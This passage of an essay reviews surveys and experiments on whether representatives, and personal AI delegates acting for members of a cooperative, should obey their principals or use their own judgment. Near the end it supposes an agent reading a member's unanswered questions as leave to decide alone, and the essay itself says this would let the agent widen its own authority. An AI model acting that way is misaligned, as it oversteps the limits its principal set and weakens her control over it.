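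More recent results are less one-sided. *Citizens’ Preferences for Representation Styles* (Martini and Marzi, 2026) analyses a January 2025 survey of about 15,000 people in eight European countries. Respondents used a scale from 0 to 10 to say what MPs should do when they disagree with their party's voters. Forty-two percent chose the half of the scale that favours following the voters, 43 percent chose the half that favours the MP's own judgment, and 15 percent chose the midpoint. Support for following the voters was highest in Belgium, at 51.6 percent. In the United Kingdom, 56.3 percent preferred the MP's own judgment and about 32 percent preferred following the voters.

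The two surveys asked about obeying different people, so they don't show that the British changed their minds after Brexit. YouGov asked about an MP's constituents, and the later survey asked about the party's voters. A Labour supporter with a Conservative MP gains little if that MP obeys Conservative voters. YouGov also offered no midpoint. Support for obedience might be higher with an AI delegate, because it would be obeying the principal herself, which removes one reason to prefer independent judgment.

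Pew's question also mixes two of the issues that Rehfeld separates. The member of Congress who defies her constituents uses her own judgment and puts the country ahead of her district. Someone who disapproves of her might still want an agent that uses its own judgment purely for their benefit.

Trust and party are only loosely related to people's answers. Martini and Marzi found that people most satisfied with democracy placed themselves about one point closer to the trustee end than the least satisfied. Voters for populist parties were 0.6 points closer to the delegate end than mainstream voters. Whether someone's party was in government made no clear difference. Left-wing voters leaned towards obedience in Belgium but towards independent judgment in Germany and Italy.

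These differences are small compared with the variation between individuals, which had a standard deviation of almost 3.5 points. An agent could not reliably predict from its principal's party and her opinion of democracy whether she wanted it to obey her. The average answer was almost exactly 5, but answers clustered at both ends of the scale as well as in the middle, so an agent that compromised between obedience and its own judgment would suit relatively few people.

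Politicians offer much less variety. Mongrain, Junius and Brack, in *As you wish?* (2025), compared citizens with MPs in 13 countries. Most MPs preferred to act as trustees, and citizens who wanted delegates were poorly matched in every country. Even among populist, opposition and working-class MPs, whose views were closer to the public's, few wanted to act as delegates. Personal agents could fill this gap, because one member of the cooperative can have an agent that obeys and her neighbour one that uses its judgment, whereas an MP has to treat them both alike.

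### Putting the question to people about AI

Surveys about AI in politics mostly ask whether it should help politicians or replace them. In November 2024, Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara (2025), in *Democracy by algorithm?*, surveyed people in the UK (990 usable responses) and Japan (2,117). People rated their support from 1 to 5 for "AI supporting parliamentarians to take better decisions" and for "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians".

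Average support for AI that helps MPs was below the midpoint of the scale in both countries, at 2.12 in the UK and 2.48 in Japan. Support for AI that makes decisions was lower, at 1.40 in the UK, where nearly four in five people gave the lowest possible answer, and 2.21 in Japan. The drop was much larger in the UK.

In both the UK and Japan, people who trusted the government more were more willing to let MPs use AI. In Japan they were also more willing to let AI decide, but in the UK trust in government had no significant effect on support for that. Right-leaning Britons were more supportive of both uses, while ideology had no significant effect in Japan. Opinions of AI itself mattered more. When these opinions were added to the analysis of support for AI that helps British MPs, the share of variation explained rose from 10 to 27 percent.

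These results seem to conflict with the 2021 poll in which a narrow majority of Europeans wanted AI to replace at least some politicians. Chinese respondents were even keener, according to Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026). But people asked about replacing some politicians may think of the ones they want gone, while people asked about "AI or robots" may picture a machine in the legislature. The earlier poll was also taken before ChatGPT, when few people had used a language model.

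An AI that replaces a politician makes decisions for millions of people, many of whom didn't choose it, while a personal delegate answers to the one person who chose it. No large survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether a personal delegate should follow its principal's instructions, predict her choices or act on its own view of her interests.

### Reactions after being represented

The experiment by Anthis and colleagues comes closer, because its American participants judged the idea after an agent had spoken for them. They also tried two other procedures. In one, they joined a discussion themselves, with AI agents as the other members. In the other, a single AI interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. On a scale from 1 to 10, they rated taking part themselves at 7.6, having an agent speak for them at 6.9 and the single AI at 6.1.

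Participants preferred having an agent to leaving the decision to one AI that had heard their views. In separate questions about the fairness of the procedure, they rated having an agent about as highly as taking part. They split evenly between preferring an agent and preferring a discussion with other humans, though they had not tried such a discussion in the study.

People were much more receptive to this than to having an AI attend a meeting for them, which only 9.5 percent would allow. Familiarity may have helped. The result may also have been easy to accept because the groups were dividing an imaginary budget. Despite this acceptance, 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried that someone could manipulate the agents.

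The experiment also gives indirect evidence of how firmly people want an agent to defend their views. Anthis and colleagues randomly made some agents less cooperative, which tended to make them push harder for what their principals wanted. People with these agents were more inclined than average to prefer being represented over speaking for themselves. One participant whose agent gave way complained that it had been "steamrolled".

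The traits people like in their own agent may be bad for the group. In simulations with invented principals and Gemini models, having an agent in the discussion brought the final budget about 6 percentage points closer to what its principal wanted. Moving the agent from least to most cooperative on a ten-point scale reduced that gain by about 3 points. If everyone learned this and chose a stubborn agent, the advantage of stubbornness would largely cancel out, and the agents would be less likely to find a compromise.

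Reactions to a procedure may also depend on who won. *Procedural Congruence and the Delegate-Trustee Dilemma* summarises earlier research in which people judged a majority vote more or less legitimate depending on turnout, the size of the majority and whether they liked the outcome. A cooperative checking whether its members accept votes by agents should therefore pay particular attention to the losing side. Members might also disagree about what the turnout was. If agents cast 90 of the 100 votes, some would say that nearly everyone voted and others that only ten people did.

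### What a survey can settle

A survey can show which arrangements people would tolerate and which default would annoy the fewest. In the cooperative, a survey could inform the common rule on whether agents may vote.

A survey can only suggest a starting point for deciding whether each member's agent should obey her or use its own judgment. If the cooperative's members were divided like the Europeans in Martini and Marzi's study, any single default would differ from what at least 57 percent of them had chosen. It would be better to make each member choose when she sets up her agent.

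Surveys can't establish whether an agent correctly infers what a person wants. A member who says she trusts her agent may never have seen it vote on a hard question. In Fell's study, most people felt well represented, but their agents' agreement with them ranged from good to poor.

Using surveys as evidence here is circular. The dispute is about how much weight stated preferences deserve, and people's survey answers about delegation are themselves stated preferences. Anyone who cites a survey to show that agents should follow instructions has already assumed that people's statements are a good guide.

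What people do may not match what they say. *When AI Acts For You (Or As You)*, the Collective Intelligence Project's report on an earlier round of the Dialogues, found that about eight in ten people preferred agents that ask permission in high-stakes matters, even if this makes them slower. Yet few Habermolt users corrected their agents, and few investors chose a voting policy in Vanguard's pilot. People may want the right to be consulted without wanting to answer every message. Or they may have meant what they said about high-stakes matters such as money and medicine, but not cared about a non-binding discussion.

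If the member said she wanted to be asked but has ignored the last ten questions, the agent might infer that she would rather it decided alone. That could be accurate, but it would let the agent use her silence to expand its own authority. Her statement sets the limits of what she has permitted, whether or not it accurately describes what she wants. The agent can reasonably use her behaviour to decide when to send its questions and how to word them, but it should get her permission before it stops asking. She might still choose badly, as many participants in the lottery experiment did when they had to pick the more accurate of two agents.

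A cooperative could learn more by combining the two kinds of evidence. It would first ask members how they want an agent to behave. It would then give them real agents for minor motions, randomly setting half to consult before voting and half to vote and report afterwards. Members could change the setting at any time. If most kept the setting they started with, that would be weak evidence of what they wanted. If members in both groups tended to switch to the setting they had named beforehand, the cooperative would have more reason to trust the survey answers.
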